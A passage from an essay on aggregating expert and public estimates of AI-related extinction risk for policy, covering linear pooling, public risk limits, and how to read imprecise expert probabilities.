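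This approach needs each group's forecasting record on questions similar to extinction, which researchers don't have. When the next XPT questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction. Even a good record over eight years won't guarantee a good estimate for 2100.

Dietrich and List show that a linear pool generally can't use different weights for different events in the same set of possibilities, such as more weight for the public on job losses and more for experts on extinction. Suppose experts give 3% to extinction, 7% to a lesser catastrophe and 90% to neither, while the public gives 2%, 18% and 80%. If the experts have 90% of the weight on extinction and half on the other two outcomes, the pooled figures are 2.9%, 12.5% and 85%, which add up to 100.4% instead of 100%.

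### Expert estimates and a public limit

The remaining option is to judge forecasters' estimates against a limit the public sets. This prevents the double counting, as long as nobody adds the public's own estimate to the forecasters' figure. Government would need a careful way to set the limit, such as a citizens' assembly followed by a vote, and forecasts of the outcome the limit covers.

The arrangement gives no clear answer when the limit falls between the experts' estimates, as a limit of 1% does in the XPT. The public could set a rule for such cases in advance, for example that a project can proceed only if both estimates are below the limit. The public should set this rule as well as the limit because both are choices about how cautious to be, but the rule would give a veto to whichever group was more pessimistic. Campaigners and companies would then have a strong interest in who got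 onto the panels.

Expert estimates also depend on how fast experts assume AI will progress. In the LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A government willing to accept at most a 5% chance of such a catastrophe would find the risk acceptable if progress is slow but not if it is rapid. It would have to either estimate how fast AI will progress or set conditions that take effect if progress speeds up.

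Some expert figures may be too imprecise to compare with any limit on acceptable risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people in AI labs who put the chance of doom at 10% can mean that they are enormously uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But if a researcher means only "I really don't know", a government shouldn't treat the 10% like a figure from crash statistics. It should ask how the researcher arrived at 10% and whether 1% would have seemed just as reasonable. If both seem reasonable, the public would need to decide how much uncertainty about extinction to accept, as well as how high a probability.
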